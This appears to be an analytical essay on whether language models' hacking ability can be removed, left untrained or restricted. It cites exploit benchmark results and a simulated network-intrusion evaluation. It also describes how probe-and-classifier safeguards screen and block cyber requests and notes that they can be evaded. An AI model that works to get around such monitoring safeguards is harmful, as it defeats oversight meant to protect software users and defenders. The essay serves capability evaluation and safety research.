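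Hacking is different because so much of it is ordinary programming. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out why it crashes, write a test and try again when the test fails. A programmer fixing the same flaw does most of this too. Text about how memory errors arise is useful for both tasks, so filtering it out would make the model worse at writing safe code. A developer could still leave out material specific to attacks, but that may achieve little if the model can work out the missing steps from what it knows about software.

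Removing one capability may do little damage to distant ones, but it would probably damage close relatives. Overwriting one domain's top neurons mostly damaged tasks in that domain. However, code, arithmetic and logic all belonged to the same domain, so removing hacking ability this way would almost certainly damage programming ability too. Reinforcement learning on one subject also tends to improve code and mathematics more than other subjects, which makes it hard to improve programming while keeping a closely related ability weak.

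### Reducing cyber ability in Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It also called the model a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering. If the efforts worked, hacking ability should have stayed level or fallen while general ability rose.

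The scores roughly fit that. The Decoder reports that accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model could reproduce 73% of the known software flaws in a test called CyberGym, compared with 74% for Opus 4.6. Both models scored 96% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, a score too close to the maximum to be informative.

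The results of a test on the Firefox browser are more mixed. The model receives crashes that an earlier model found in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, and has to turn one into a working attack. Opus 4.7 fully succeeded in 1.2% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%, so neither could do it reliably. But partial success became much more common. thezvi reports it in 22.8% of attempts for Opus 4.6 and 45.2% for Opus 4.7, while Anthropic later reported at least partial success in 35.2% of attempts for Opus 4.7. By either figure, part of the skill improved despite the attempt to reduce it.

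Figures that Anthropic published with the next model, Opus 4.8, allow a rough check on the size of any reduction.

| Model | Anthropic's capability index | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 73.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | 78.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 158.3 | 83.1% |

A straight line through the lower two rows, extended back to an index of 154.1, predicts a CyberGym score of 76.6% for Opus 4.7. The actual score is 3.5 points lower. A successful reduction would lower the score, but the gap is small, and a curved relationship between the index and CyberGym would also produce it. Anthropic hasn't described its method or published results for an otherwise identical model trained without the reduction. The score is therefore consistent with a slight selective reduction and rules out a large one, at least for reproducing known flaws.

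### Leaving cyber training out of Claude Opus 5

Anthropic did not try to remove any capability from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and that any hacking skill probably comes from general improvements. Even so, the model is far better at hacking than Opus 4.8.

The table below compares five Claude models, all tested without safeguards, on the Firefox test and on a harder test with open-source programs. In about 830 cases in the harder test, the model has to find a flaw by itself and then develop it into an attack.

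| Model | Firefox: partial success or better | Firefox: working attack | Open-source programs: flaw found | Open-source programs: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | not given | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 80% | 13 |

Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model in June 2026, but turns them into working attacks much less often. Finding flaws is a normal part of writing good software, while building attacks is more specialised. We would expect this pattern if hacking shares many elements with programming but also needs some of its own. Training on ordinary programming supplied almost all of the shared elements but only some of the specialised ones.

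A model can become much better at cyberattacks without deliberate training in security. Without such training, the rate of working attacks on Firefox rose from 8.8% with Opus 4.8 to 52.4% with Opus 5. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on a simulated company network, where an attacker has to link many steps across different machines. Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, a result AISI considers comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly protected company networks once it has access to them, though none of the simulated networks had people defending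 it.

These results are good evidence that a dangerous skill can develop without targeted training if it is close to a skill the developer is trying to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 fits the same explanation. Anthropic says that Sonnet 5's cyber skill, like Opus 5's, probably comes from general capabilities and not from targeted training. But Opus 5 is more capable overall, and it was much more dangerous on a test of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where it produced 99 complete attacks and Sonnet 5 produced none.

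It is harder to judge whether leaving out the training held Opus 5 back. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them as deliberate. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many tests of other abilities, including several in AI research, which is some evidence that leaving out the training mainly affected exploitation. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes only part of the gap between the two models to the missing training, and the rest may come from Mythos 5's larger size. Exploiting a flaw is also harder than finding one, so a slightly weaker model would fall behind on exploitation first, whatever its training.

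The comparison also depends on how Anthropic trained the Mythos models, and reports disagree about this. If Mythos Preview had no security training either, as one report claims, then missing security training can't explain why Opus 5 builds fewer working attacks than Mythos Preview. If the Mythos models did have such training, the gap is a rough estimate of what it added. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the training for outsiders to tell which is true. It reports that the later Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

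### Restricting access instead

Anthropic kept its most capable model's hacking ability and restricted who could use it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners that defend important software, and Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the safeguards against hacking. A *probe*, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every request. Suspicious requests go to a second AI model, and the combined results determine whether the request is blocked. On most of Anthropic's products, Opus 4.8 handles blocked requests.

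Safeguards of this kind can have a much larger selective effect than any removal method has shown for hacking. With its own safeguards on, Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and its score on the Firefox test fell to zero. On requests that don't trigger the safeguards, a model performs exactly as it would without them.

Access rules can also separate uses that require the same ability. Opus 5 will look for flaws in source code, which a program's own developers normally have, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine. Removing a capability could hardly make that distinction, because a model that can find flaws in source code probably has most of what it needs to find them in compiled programs. Anthropic can also exempt security professionals from some of the blocks.

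The disadvantage is that the capability still exists. Anthropic considers its safeguards extremely difficult to get around, but not impossible. They also work only while the developer controls access to the model, so filtering and routing matter most for models whose weights are published. With routing, a developer could also offer a similar pair of models, giving trusted users the version with the reserved parts intact and everybody else the version without them.

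Anthropic also restricts biology with classifiers, although filtering has worked best on subjects of that kind. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) still treated its new models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, as able to significantly help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and it used classifiers to block such requests. Claude Opus 5.5 had broader safeguards that also limit some legitimate biology research. Restricting access therefore also limits useful capabilities, but only for certain requests, and the developer can change the restrictions later.

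Anthropic wanted its partners to have the hacking ability, so it had a reason to keep it in the weights even if removing it would have been easy. The Fable and Mythos arrangement therefore isn't evidence that removal had failed. The probe can detect from the model's activity that a request concerns hacking, which shows that the model represents the topic in a recognisable way. But the model could still use its ordinary programming components to hack, rather than separate machinery.

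### From removal to internal structure

Successfully filtering a subject out of the training data is weak evidence about how an ordinary model works inside. The filtered model never learned the subject, so its failures don't show where another model stores that knowledge. The experiments do show that a model needs training text on the subject and that general ability doesn't replace it. That counts against a single ability that explains all of a model's performance, but it fits every account in which specific knowledge matters too.

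Rathi and Radford also found it easier to train filtered models than unfiltered ones to refuse medical questions appropriately. Recognising a medical question therefore requires much less knowledge than answering it. A developer who removes a hazardous subject from the training data may still be able to teach the model to decline questions about it.

Routing shows what structure is possible. The penalty for routing biology is small, which shows that a model can work without shared storage for that subject. The penalty for routing other abilities would be a measure of how much they depend on shared components. If confining hacking to its own components took far more compute or made the model much worse at programming, that would suggest that hacking overlaps with other abilities. The published experiments haven't tried this, and it would require models with far more than 254 million weights.

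Evidence about a finished model has to come from changing that model, through unlearning or ablation. If removing one capability lasts and leaves the others intact, that would be good evidence of separate components. Damage to other capabilities is harder to interpret, because it could come from a shared mechanism, an imprecise method or general disruption. If the targeted capability survives, the method may have missed part of it.

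Hacking may have survived in Opus 5 because one central ability serves both hacking and programming, or because the two share many small elements. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to check whether dangerous capabilities far from programming also improved. Opus 5 improved significantly on automated biology tests as well as on hacking, which slightly favours the first explanation. But Anthropic also reports broad gains in scientific reasoning, and without knowing how much biology the training contained, we can't say whether those gains came from programming.

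A better experiment would train two large models in the same way, but give one of them no security text or security tasks. If that model fell behind only at hacking, the skill would be largely separable. If it also got worse at ordinary programming, the two skills would draw on some of the same learning. Researchers could then give both models the same written background on a harmless practice task. If the gap closed, the model without security training would have lacked only facts. If the gap remained, hacking would depend on something a model acquires through practice, which a developer might be able to withhold more reliably than knowledge.
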